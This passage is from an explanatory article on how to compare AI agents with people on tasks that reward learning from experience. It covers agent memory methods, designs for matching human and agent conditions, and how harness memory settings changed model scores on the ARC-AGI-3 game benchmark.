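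These differences are uncertain because results depended heavily on task order. With one method, GPT-5.4's customer-service score averaged 50% over three orders, with a spread of 36 points either way. The pattern across models is clearer. Memory improved the average score in 27 of 30 combinations of method and condition for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, but in only 4 of 15 for GPT-5.4, which had the lowest score without memory. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model that fails more often fills its memory with poorer material.

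*Evo-Memory*, by Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), reports much larger gains. On four sets of interactive tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average success rate rose from a baseline of 24% to 63% with ExpRAG, which retrieves similar past tasks and shows them to the model as examples. It reached 78% with ReMem, which also lets the model prune and reorganise its memory before acting. Gains were larger where the tasks in a set resembled each other. On exam-style questions and tool-use exercises, the average rose only from 54% to 59% with ExpRAG and 58% with ReMem.

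The agents in *Evo-Memory* were told whether each answer was correct, while those in *AgentStream* had to judge for themselves. This could explain part of the difference between the two studies, and the older models in *Evo-Memory* also had more room to improve.

Storing failed attempts can lower an agent's success rate. When Wei and colleagues kept failed episodes alongside successful ones, the success rate of ExpRAG, which reuses whole episodes as examples, fell from 59% to 25% on ALFWorld with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The success rates of most methods that did not reuse whole episodes changed much less. Ouyang and colleagues found that adding failures lowered Agent Workflow Memory's success rate on shopping tasks from 44.4% to 42.2%, but raised ReasoningBank's from 46.5% to 49.7%. Stored failures seem to help when the memory marks them as warnings and to do harm when the agent may copy them.

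### Repeated passes over the same tasks

Most of these tests measure whether experience with one task helps with the next. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) distinguishes this from improving at a single task by retrying it, which is closer to what a person does when replaying a game. Two recent studies returned agents to the same tasks without clearing what they had learned.

Wang and colleagues tested AdMem by running Claude Haiku 4.5 on 20 text-adventure tasks three times. Before each action, the agent states what it expects to happen. Another model compares this prediction with the result and writes an entry for long-term memory. The system later deletes entries it rarely retrieves and merges those it almost always retrieves together.

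| Agent | First pass | Second pass | Third pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory between tasks | 40% | not run | not run |
| Long-term memory without planning or summaries | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Full AdMem system | 45% | 50% | 60% |

The full system improved by three tasks out of 20. The agent without memory had only one pass, which can't show how much its score would vary by chance. In a separate single pass over the same tasks, AdMem solved 50% instead of 45%. The other memory agent also improved with each pass, but after three it was still behind the agent without memory. Judged by improvement alone, it would look like the better of the two. In the same study, Agent Workflow Memory did worse than no memory in seven of the eight task sets.

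Zhao and colleagues gave agents five attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks and 155 WebArena-Lite tasks, which use working copies of websites. The table shows average success over the five attempts with GPT-5-mini, and the total cost of the model calls.

| Memory method | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | WebArena-Lite success | WebArena-Lite cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | $43.60 | 46.5% | $23.80 |
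| Past transcripts | 40.8% | $188.80 | 45.8% | $32.80 |
| Reflexion | 51.8% | $78.40 | 47.7% | $25.50 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 59.0% | $58.80 | 49.6% | $25.40 |
| EvoTest | 71.3% | $61.20 | 55.6% | $85.20 |
| StepLearn | 84.0% | $48.60 | 59.9% | $31.10 |

StepLearn solved 85.1% of the ALFWorld tasks in the first round and stayed between 81.3% and 85.8% over all five rounds, so its high average does not reflect steady improvement. Its advantage came from learning within each episode and from other tasks earlier in the first round. Agent Workflow Memory fell from 62.7% to 53.7% as its experience grew. On the web tasks, StepLearn also retrieved examples of past successes, so its lead there may not come from the tested rules alone.

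Transcripts were by far the most expensive form of memory relative to their benefit on ALFWorld. In a run of ten equally long episodes, an agent that keeps every transcript starts the tenth with nine old ones in its prompt. Across the run, it averages 4.5 old transcripts per step, on top of the current episode. Zhao and colleagues calculated the cost of repeated text at the full rate, and discounts for it would narrow the gap.

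Methods that store less text have other drawbacks. AdMem needed up to three times as many model calls per step and took up to twice as long. Good memory can offset some of this extra work and time by reducing the number of steps in each episode. In tests by Wei and colleagues, ReMem cut the average number of steps in an ALFWorld task from 22.6 to 11.5.

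## Ways of matching the conditions

An evaluator can switch an agent's memory on or off between attempts but can't stop a person from remembering earlier ones. To compare them fairly, the evaluator has to change what the agent keeps or which people take part. The same data can lead to opposite conclusions depending on the evaluator's choice.

### One set of scores, opposite headlines

Suppose people win a game 50% of the time on their first episode and 80% of the time on their tenth. An agent wins 60% of the time if the harness resets it after every episode, and 70% of the time on its tenth episode if it keeps its memory. The table shows the four comparisons these invented numbers allow.

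| Invented win rates | Agent reset after each episode: 60% | Agent with memory, tenth episode: 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, first episode: 50% | Agent leads by 10 points | Agent leads by 20 points |
| Experienced person, tenth episode: 80% | Person leads by 20 points | Person leads by 10 points |

The same agent score could support one accurate news report that AI beats people at an unfamiliar game (top left) and another that people are still far ahead (bottom left). In the second comparison, though, the person had nine episodes of experience and the agent had none.

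Even the two like-for-like comparisons disagree. The agent scores higher when neither side has experience, but the person scores higher when both do, because experience added 30 points to the human score and only 10 to the agent's. An evaluator who measured only one score for each side would miss this.

### Seven designs

Evaluators can match people and agents in several ways, often in combination.

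| Design | What is equal | What stays unequal | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run for both | Neither side has seen the task | Background knowledge, familiarity with the controls | Who copes better with a new task? |
| Several episodes for both, with memory | Number of episodes | Accuracy of memory, fatigue | Who improves more with practice? |
| A new person for each episode, against a reset agent | No memory of earlier episodes | People differ from each other more than runs of one model do | How often do newcomers succeed? |
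| A chain of people who pass on notes, against an agent that keeps only notes | Only text survives an episode | Each new person has different skills | How much experience can a note carry? |
| Re-shuffled task | Memorised answers stop working | New details may confuse one side more | Who learned the rule? |
| Same instructions, tools and scratch paper | Information and aids | Speed and skill in using them | Who does better with the same resources? |
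| Balanced task order | Each task comes early and late equally often | Practice still raises scores overall | Do the differences between tasks depend on their order? |

### First attempts

A first-run test is the simplest to explain, and ARC-AGI-3 uses one for its human baseline. Memory still matters in such a test because an agent may lose its history after each action.

Each person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so collecting many first attempts requires many people. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a study of tutorials that teach people to spot deceptive reviews, used 480 people in its first experiment, each in only one condition.

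The natural counterpart to ten strangers is ten separate runs of an agent. This design makes average success rates reasonably comparable. The best result out of ten is less comparable, because a group of ten people may include an expert, while ten runs of one model are likely to share weaknesses.

### Several attempts with memory

The best-known early comparison of people and an agent over repeated attempts is *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023). The team, from the AI company DeepMind, trained an agent called AdA by reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D world. Each task has its own rules about what happens when objects meet, some of which are hidden. In one task, the player has to create a black cube by bringing the right objects together, and then hold it. The wrong combination destroys the ingredients.

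AdA's weights stayed fixed during the test. AdA kept its memory between attempts at the same task and lost it before the next task. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds.

The researchers tested people and AdA with limits of one, two, three, five or eight attempts per task. They could start AdA afresh for each limit, but each of the 100 human players could do each of the 30 tasks under only one limit. This left about 19 people for every combination of task and limit.

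The researchers scored only the last attempt because players knew how many attempts they had left. A player with eight attempts can use the third to experiment, so the score on that attempt doesn't show how well they would have done if they had only three and had to try to win on the last.

Both people and AdA improved with more attempts. On most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as people did, especially over the first few attempts. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations rarely came up in AdA's training. AdA solved a few tasks that people could not, probably because those tasks required precise control.

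Some conditions still differed. People saw images at 800 by 600 pixels, compared with 96 by 72 for the agents, and had unlimited time to read the visible rules before each attempt. But they also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. To allow for such differences, the researchers also plotted each side's results as a share of its own best score. This makes the shapes of the two curves easier to compare but hides any difference in absolute scores.

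The largest difference was in preparation. People did 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the game's mechanics, while AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. The study supports the claim that a trained AdA adapts to a new task in this world in about as many attempts as a person, but not that AdA needs as little experience overall.

AdA was not a language model, but Bai and colleagues used the same memory boundaries in their later tests of language-model agents.

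### The order of the tasks

AdA started each task without memory of the previous one, but the human players remembered all the tasks they had done. The researchers gave each person the tasks in a different order and kept similar tasks apart. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) recommend either a random order or counterbalancing, where the orders are arranged so that each task appears equally often in each position.

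A balanced order spreads the effect of practice evenly but doesn't remove it. Suppose people score 50 on whichever of two games they play first and 60 on the one they play second. If everyone plays the games in the same order, the second looks easier by 10 points. If half play them in the opposite order, both games average 55.

Suppose people score 50 on their first game and 60 on their second because of what they remember from the first. An equally capable agent that resets between games would score 50 on both, so people would appear 5 points better on average, entirely because of carryover. Using only each person's first game would remove this advantage but would discard half the data.

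Balancing the order of the games also works less well when players learn more from one game than from the other. If playing game A reveals a trick that game B requires, but playing B doesn't help with A in the same way, B's average score rises more than A's. An agent that keeps its memory between tasks needs to play the games in the same variety of orders as the people do.

### Passing notes between people

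The closest human match to an agent that keeps only notes between attempts is a chain of people. One person plays, writes a note and leaves, and the next person reads the note before playing.

*Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) studied ten chains of eight people. Each person played ten simple video games, with two lives per game, and had to work out what the coloured blocks in them did. The blocks stood for objects such as monsters and keys. Afterwards, players could edit the message they had received before passing it on, and their bonus depended partly on how well the next person did.

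The first people in the chains completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people from an earlier study who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average lone player in roughly the same number of lives.

The areas under the two groups' learning curves also had a correlation of 0.87 across games, so both groups tended to find the same games hard. The correlation could be this high even if one group learned faster at every game.

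The conditions for chains and lone players were not quite equal. Each new person in a chain had to start from the first level, while lone players resumed at the level where they had died. Unlimited lives may also have encouraged lone players to experiment more. The message box already contained the previous message, so good advice could survive a player who did badly. An agent whose harness replaces its notes after every episode doesn't have that protection.

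Replacing the player hurt performance much more in an experiment reported in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024). People combined materials to discover tools, then used the tools to build virtual totem poles. A record listed the recipe for each tool they had found. In one condition, four people each played a 25-minute session and passed the record to the next. In another, the same person played all four sessions on separate days and received their own record each time.

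The returning players did far better than the chains. Both had a record of the previous session's discoveries, so the returning players' advantage came from what they had learned and remembered themselves. They might have remembered failed combinations, for example, which the record left out. They also had more practice, and didn't have to spend time studying somebody else's discoveries. Six of the 59 people in this condition dropped out between sessions, so those who finished may have been unusually keen.

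The two experiments may have come out differently partly because their notes had different formats. Tessler and colleagues let people write anything, including warnings and strategies, whereas the totem record contained only recipes. An evaluator who compares an agent with a chain of people should therefore give both the same kind of note, with the same length limit and the same freedom to edit it.

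*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a single handover on similar video games. Of the 120 human players, 40 had no advice, 40 received advice from an earlier human player, and 40 received it from an AI player. Human advice reduced the median number of attempts that people needed from 4 to 2.25. It also reduced the median from 2.5 to 1.25 for the researchers' own AI system, which combines a language model with explicit reasoning about possible rules.

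Advice helped people least in games that required quick reactions and precise control. It could also mislead, since about 11% of the human messages contained an error. In one game, a message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the AI player who received it never touched green blocks for three episodes, while other players touched them about five times on average. A wrong note can therefore mislead a person who inherits it, just as a wrong stored rule can mislead an agent.

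The AI players learned more from AI-written advice than from human advice, which often included analogies and remarks about feelings. For people, the difference was not statistically significant. An agent that reads its own notes may therefore have an advantage over a person who reads notes written by a stranger.

Colas and colleagues also ran chains of ten AI players with two lives each. Performance rose over the generations in the eight games that the first generation had not already mastered, although in two games later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. In one of those two, two strategies worked, and a message that described only one could steer later players away from the other. People in this study passed advice on only once, so we cannot tell whether human chains would have improved at the same pace.

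Over a longer chain, people may also keep passing on a poor idea because it sounds right. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, 480 people in 40 chains read three pieces of advice from the previous generation and chose one to follow. Inefficient solutions persisted partly because they were intuitively appealing.

Chains need many people, and one careless player can affect everyone who follows. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* proposes a method that needs fewer people for some tasks. Researchers show the same person several examples of earlier work, from poor to excellent, and measure how well they do after each. If people usually improve on what they saw, a chain should improve too. This wouldn't work for a game with one hidden rule, because a person who has read a good note can't forget the rule before reading a bad one.

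### Changing the details

Reshuffling a task between episodes helps distinguish players who learned the rule from those who memorised the answer. Suppose the king from the earlier example still refuses red food, but each episode has a new menu. A player who memorised the safe dishes has to start again, whereas one who worked out the rule can use it immediately.

The same change may not be equally hard for people and agents. When Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in their platform game, it slowed people down far more than it slowed the agent. New versions of a task can also differ in difficulty, which can hide a learner's improvement.

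*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) changes the appearance of tasks but keeps the same answers. It includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate different eras of web design. Each of its 231 goals, such as finding a fact or buying a product, exists in all six versions, so a person who has found a fact on one version can repeat it on the next without using the site.

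Ishmam and Marino measured human performance in two stages. People first did the tasks on one version. They then repeated all the tasks they had failed, along with some harder ones, on all six versions. They did not learn which of their earlier answers were correct, and the harder tasks made it less obvious that a repeated task was one they had failed.

People scored 97.1% on all six versions. But they repeated only some of the tasks on every version, so the scores can't come from measuring each task separately on each version. The identical scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that changes in web design don't affect people.

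The agents' scores are averages over three runs, with no second stage for failed tasks. The best result, from a small open model trained on the benchmark's training tasks, was 37.7%. People scored almost 60 points more, so their second chance hardly matters here, but it could determine which group scored higher on a benchmark where the gap was only a few points.

### Instructions, tools and scratch paper

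If an agent's prompt explains the goal and lists the available actions, people need the same information. Memory aids are harder to match, because a person's notebook holds far less than an agent's full transcript. A searchable log of every move would be closer to the transcript, but a person would need much longer to read it.

Cowley and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in a test of learning from few examples. They showed 134 people five examples from each of five categories of object and one example from a sixth, then asked them to sort new objects into the six categories. The computer program that people were compared with stored its examples perfectly, so the researchers gave people blurred images of each category as reminders. They also used invented, computer-generated objects and labelled the familiar categories with letters so that people couldn't rely on what they already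 knew.

| Average accuracy | People | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, five examples | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Easy, one example | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Hard, five examples | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| Hard, one example | 70.4% | 36.7% |

The program did better than people on the hard questions when it had five examples, but much worse when it had one. The reminders may have made the human scores slightly too high. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that people might have ignored the instructions and compared the new object directly with the blurred images instead of using what they had learned. They don't claim that their precautions made the test perfectly equivalent for people and the program.

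Readers can judge such differences only if the evaluator reports them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, recommends reporting how many people were in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Under the standard, a developer with no human baseline should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible. For tasks with repeated attempts, a useful report would also state how many attempts each side had, what feedback they received and which resets applied to the agent.

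### Different ideas of a fair comparison

Researchers who make these comparisons agree that raw scores can mislead, but they emphasise different remedies. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, starts from a distinction in psychology and linguistics between what someone knows (competence) and what they show in a test (performance). For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to expect objects to fall, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

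Firestone suggests three ways to keep such obstacles from distorting a comparison, all illustrated with image recognition:

- Limit the machine like a person. Researchers passed images through a model of the human retina before a neural network saw them. Alterations that could still fool the network then often fooled people too.
- Limit the person like a machine. Networks had labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which seemed bizarre. But the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
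- Give each side a task that suits it. People recognise an image from a small fragment until the fragment shrinks below a certain size, when their accuracy drops sharply. Networks at first seemed to decline gradually, but the researchers had chosen the fragments to suit people. With fragments chosen for networks, the networks showed the same sharp drop.

An evaluator could match memory by letting the agent keep only a few notes, or by using a new person for each episode. The evaluator could instead let each side use the memory that suits it best, giving the agent a full transcript and letting the person play several episodes as usual.

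Cowley and colleagues build on Firestone's work but focus on how to run the human test. They advise evaluators to consider which human abilities might distort the result, match the questions and their difficulty as closely as possible, and follow the standards of psychology experiments. These include a pilot study, enough participants who are new to the task, and a measure of how much their results vary. Firestone is more willing to give people and AI different tasks, arguing that identical conditions are sometimes "impossible or undesirable."

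How to match the conditions depends on the question being asked. An employer who wants to know whether an agent or a new employee will do a job better needs to test both on the same job. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can learn a rule should remove obstacles that have nothing to do with learning. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank that found that a task's extra demands can hide a model's abilities. For example, if a harness requires notes in an awkward format, a low score may reflect poor formatting instead of poor learning.

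*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine machine performance sceptically but rarely apply the same scrutiny to the people chosen for comparison. It calls the resulting bias "anthropofabulation", or judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, also warn that treating people as the reference point can bias how researchers interpret results.

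Average human scores can hide large differences between people. In one game used by Colas and colleagues, players had to discover which objects combined to make new ones. Without advice, about a quarter of people tested combinations systematically and were as efficient as the AI system, while 40% couldn't finish even two of the four levels. Comparing the AI system with only the successful players would have made people look much better than they were.

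### When matching makes behaviour unnatural

Strict matching can produce a test unlike anything either side normally does. People rarely have to hand over a game to a stranger after two lives, and a company wouldn't deliberately delete its agent's useful history. The results may be a poor guide to how either would perform in practice.

Matching can also change how people and agents behave. A person who knows a stranger will take over may experiment more and write better notes than someone playing for themselves. An agent that normally sees its full transcript may be bad at writing notes because it has never needed to. A low score would then reflect an unfamiliar restriction, much as a person's low score might reflect unfamiliar controls.

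These are good reasons not to use a matched test to predict everyday performance, but the test can still help explain a difference found under normal conditions. In the invented game from the start of this section, the experienced person won 80% of the time and the agent with memory won 70%. Suppose the agent's memory consists only of notes, and that the tenth person in a human chain wins 68% of the time with similar notes. People with only notes then do about as well as the agent, so the experienced person's lead probably comes from things the notes leave out, such as remembered details or practice with the controls.

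If the tenth person in the chain won 80% of the time instead, the notes would be enough for people to do as well as an experienced player. The agent's lower score would then suggest that it writes worse notes or uses them less well. Swapping the notes between people and agents, as Colas and colleagues did with advice, could help show which.

A difference in performance is more informative if it remains after a fair attempt to remove obstacles. Firestone gives the example of image-recognition networks that performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find easy. The networks had the same two possible answers as people, and the shapes were clear enough to see, so Firestone considers this more likely to be a real difference in ability.

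Evaluators can make the restriction less unnatural by first letting both sides practise under it on other tasks. AdA had trained on tasks with between one and six attempts, and the people it was compared with had completed practice tasks, so neither side was new to the format. Evaluators can also test each side under its normal conditions to measure how much the restriction changed its performance.

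## How memory settings changed the ARC-AGI-3 comparison with people

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person seeing it for the first time. In July 2026, OpenAI almost tripled one model's score on the benchmark's public games by changing two settings that control what the model remembers while it plays. The model, the games and the human results stayed the same, so the software around the model had caused much of its apparent gap with people.

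### The games

The ARC Prize Foundation built 135 games for the benchmark, and its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, on each turn, presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

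*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a level of the game LS20. The player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching a moving marker rotates the symbol, and the player has to finish before running out of energy. A newcomer has to discover these rules by trying things and watching what changes.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine earlier discoveries with new ones. If a player reaches level 5 and has forgotten what the marker does, they have to find out again.

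The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Players can still use general expectations about objects, shapes and gravity, but everyday knowledge helps them less than it helped the players of Dubey and colleagues' platform game.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for its official tests of commercial models and another 55 for a competition.

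### The human sessions

The foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game completed. People tried about nine games in a session. Staff asked them to finish once they had spent 20 minutes on a game, and they had to stop after 30 minutes.

Each person had one attempt at each game and could not return to a completed level. They could restart the current level at any time, and they remembered what they had learned before restarting. Each game was therefore a single episode that could include many retries.

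The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, apparently because they had misunderstood how the bonus worked.

The technical report lists 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, most of which never entered the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a controlled study of 458 people. Neither document explains the difference. The smaller count may leave out people who played only rejected games, or people whose sessions ARC Prize excluded. The choice of total has little effect on the scores, because the human result for a typical game comes from only about ten people.

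ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", which means that at least two people completed each one. Across the published results for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the game r11l completed it, compared with two of the 14 who tried bp35.

### How the scoring works

The benchmark scores agents by how many actions they need compared with people. Only moves that affect the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes before each one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for each completed level:

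level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%.

An agent that matches the baseline scores 100%. One that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A level the agent doesn't complete scores zero.

Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. The table shows an invented six-level game in which the agent gets stuck on level 5.

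| Level | Weight | Human baseline (actions) | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (capped) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 60 | Not reached | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 21 and the last column to 6.46, so the agent scores 6.46 ÷ 21, or 31%. It completed two thirds of the levels and matched or beat the baseline on two of them, but the two levels it did not complete carry more than half the weight.

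A second cap stops an agent from making up for missing levels by playing the early ones very efficiently. An agent that completes only the first four levels of this game can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 21, or 48%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The 115% cap applies after squaring. The formula in the technical report instead limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 132%. But the report's text gives 115% as the highest possible level score, as does the scoring documentation. The release notes in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart* also support this, since they show that ARC Prize introduced squaring in March 2026 and raised the cap on the level score from 100% to 115% in April. An agent reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

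### Why an average person scores far below 100%

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. On 14 April, ARC Prize replaced this with the median player on each level, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). If an even number of people completed the level, the baseline is the slower of the middle two.

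ARC Prize gave luck as one reason for the change. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and a wrong guess could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by a near-perfect run penalised people for bad luck. The foundation raised the cap at the same time because players who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could still score less than 100%. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

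The median covers only the people who completed the level. In bp35, the baseline for the last level comes from the slower of two finishers, and the 12 people who didn't complete that level don't affect it.

Suppose six people try a level. Three give up, and the others finish in 50, 100 and 200 actions. The baseline is 100 actions, so the finishers score 115%, 100% and 25%. The three who gave up score zero, which brings the average for all six to 40%. The finishers alone average only 80%, because the fast player gains 15 points relative to the baseline and the slow one loses 75.

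OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. momom2, a forum commenter, used the published graphs to estimate a rough range of 40% to 80%.

At launch, the foundation reported that people could solve 100% of the games while the best AI systems scored below 1%. The first number is the share of games that at least two people completed, and the second is an efficiency score. By the estimates above, the average person's efficiency score would have been about 50%, still far ahead of every model. momom2 also objects that squaring lowers scores for performance below the baseline so much that they give little information about a system until it approaches human efficiency.

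### What the original harness deleted

The dispute was about memory within a single game, between actions, between levels, and between tries at the same level. The agents started each game afresh.

The foundation deliberately used a very simple harness and told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its "entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The harness kept the model's visible replies, but OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action.

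Suppose a model playing LS20 reasons privately that the marker rotates the symbol, that two more touches will make it match, and that the exit is on the left. It then replies with only the name of a key. On the next turn it can see the board and its own move but not its earlier reasoning, so it has to work out the rules and the plan again, and it may reach a different conclusion. A model can avoid this by writing its plan into the reply, but according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's replies contained only brief notes.

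The harness also used rolling truncation, which removed the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A picture of the board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the limit leaves room for about 42 pictures. Games can take far longer than that. In a later study by Liu and colleagues, people who completed a game used about 950 actions on average, though they had no reason to hurry. So an agent that restarted a long level might no longer be able to see why its previous try had failed.

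Before OpenAI's test, the foundation had treated low scores mainly as evidence about the models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, examined 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that had scored below half a percent. A common problem was completing a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly treating a click as a way to teleport its character. The second level required the real rule, and the model never recovered from this mistake.

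Forgetting doesn't easily explain that failure, because the model held on to its wrong idea, but it may explain others better. The foundation observed that GPT-5.5 often described the right idea but kept returning to other possibilities and never committed to a plan. A model that has to interpret the game again on every turn might well behave like this.

### OpenAI's test

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. This puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open mathematical problems and completed a Pokémon game. OpenAI ran its own comparison on the 25 public games, where the model scored 13.3% with the official harness. OpenAI then kept the model's private reasoning available from one action to the next and replaced rolling truncation with compaction, which summarises old text instead of dropping it. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

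Measured against OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, the human lead shrank from about 35 percentage points to about 10.

OpenAI published no separate score for either setting, but its account suggests that both helped. When its earlier reasoning was retained, the model spent less time on each action and followed more coherent strategies, and compaction then raised the score further. The size of each effect is unknown, as is whether one setting alone would have produced most of the gain.

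OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result, since it sells access to the model and recommends that developers use the interface with these settings. It also chose to test on public games, which could have appeared in the model's training data. Prior exposure to the games could have raised both scores, but it wouldn't easily explain the difference between them, because the same model played the same games under both settings.

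Scores on the public games don't carry over to the semi-private ones. The technical report describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's more recent *Official Testing Policy* describes them as harder. Some news coverage compared scores across the two sets. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5's score came from ARC Prize's official test, which used different games and a different harness.

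### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

In September 2026, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that keeps the notes a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the developer's features for managing context, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

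| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with no private reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness than with the maximum amount in the Standard one. Extra reasoning improved its results a great deal in the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter's better memory. The small variations in the right-hand column may be chance, since the foundation's policy is to use a single run for each score.

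The dip at low effort in the Standard harness is odd. One possible explanation is that a model with private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. A little private reasoning could then be worse than none, because the harness throws it away.

Better memory also saved money. The best Standard result cost about $26,000 and the best Provider Adapter result about $19,000, both above the $10,000 per-run limit in the foundation's testing policy. When Astra completed a game with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

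At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. That baseline is the median of the people who completed each level, which is a stronger standard than "the median tested human" cited in the foundation's summary. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in their use of actions even after AI could complete the games. It now reports that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

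In the Standard setting, Astra could keep only what it wrote down, so it invented a compact notation to record the position of each object, the length of each moving part and the next few changes to make. Using these notes, it scored 62.7%, compared with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is the like-for-like comparison. Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, had instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which combined the improvement in the model with the change of harness.

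Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores above 97% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The list gives one score per model but not the harness used, so readers who want to compare two models need to look up how ARC Prize tested each one.

### One interface for all, or each model as deployed

The foundation argues mainly that a minimal interface treats every developer's model alike. If each model uses different software, a difference in scores could come from either the model or the software. The Standard harness supplies all the information needed to complete a game and lets the model decide what to write down. The foundation believes that an AI with human-like general intelligence should be able to complete the games under those conditions.

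The foundation also worries about rewarding harness designers. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a version of the game tr87, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On bp35, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that a harness can contain its designers' understanding of particular games, which doesn't help with others.

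OpenAI replies that a simple harness isn't neutral. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products ChatGPT and Codex keep that reasoning and summarise long conversations. Discarding the reasoning puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for and customers seldom encounter. The two settings also contain no knowledge of the games, so the Duke example doesn't count against them. OpenAI recommends comparing models under the settings that best match real use.

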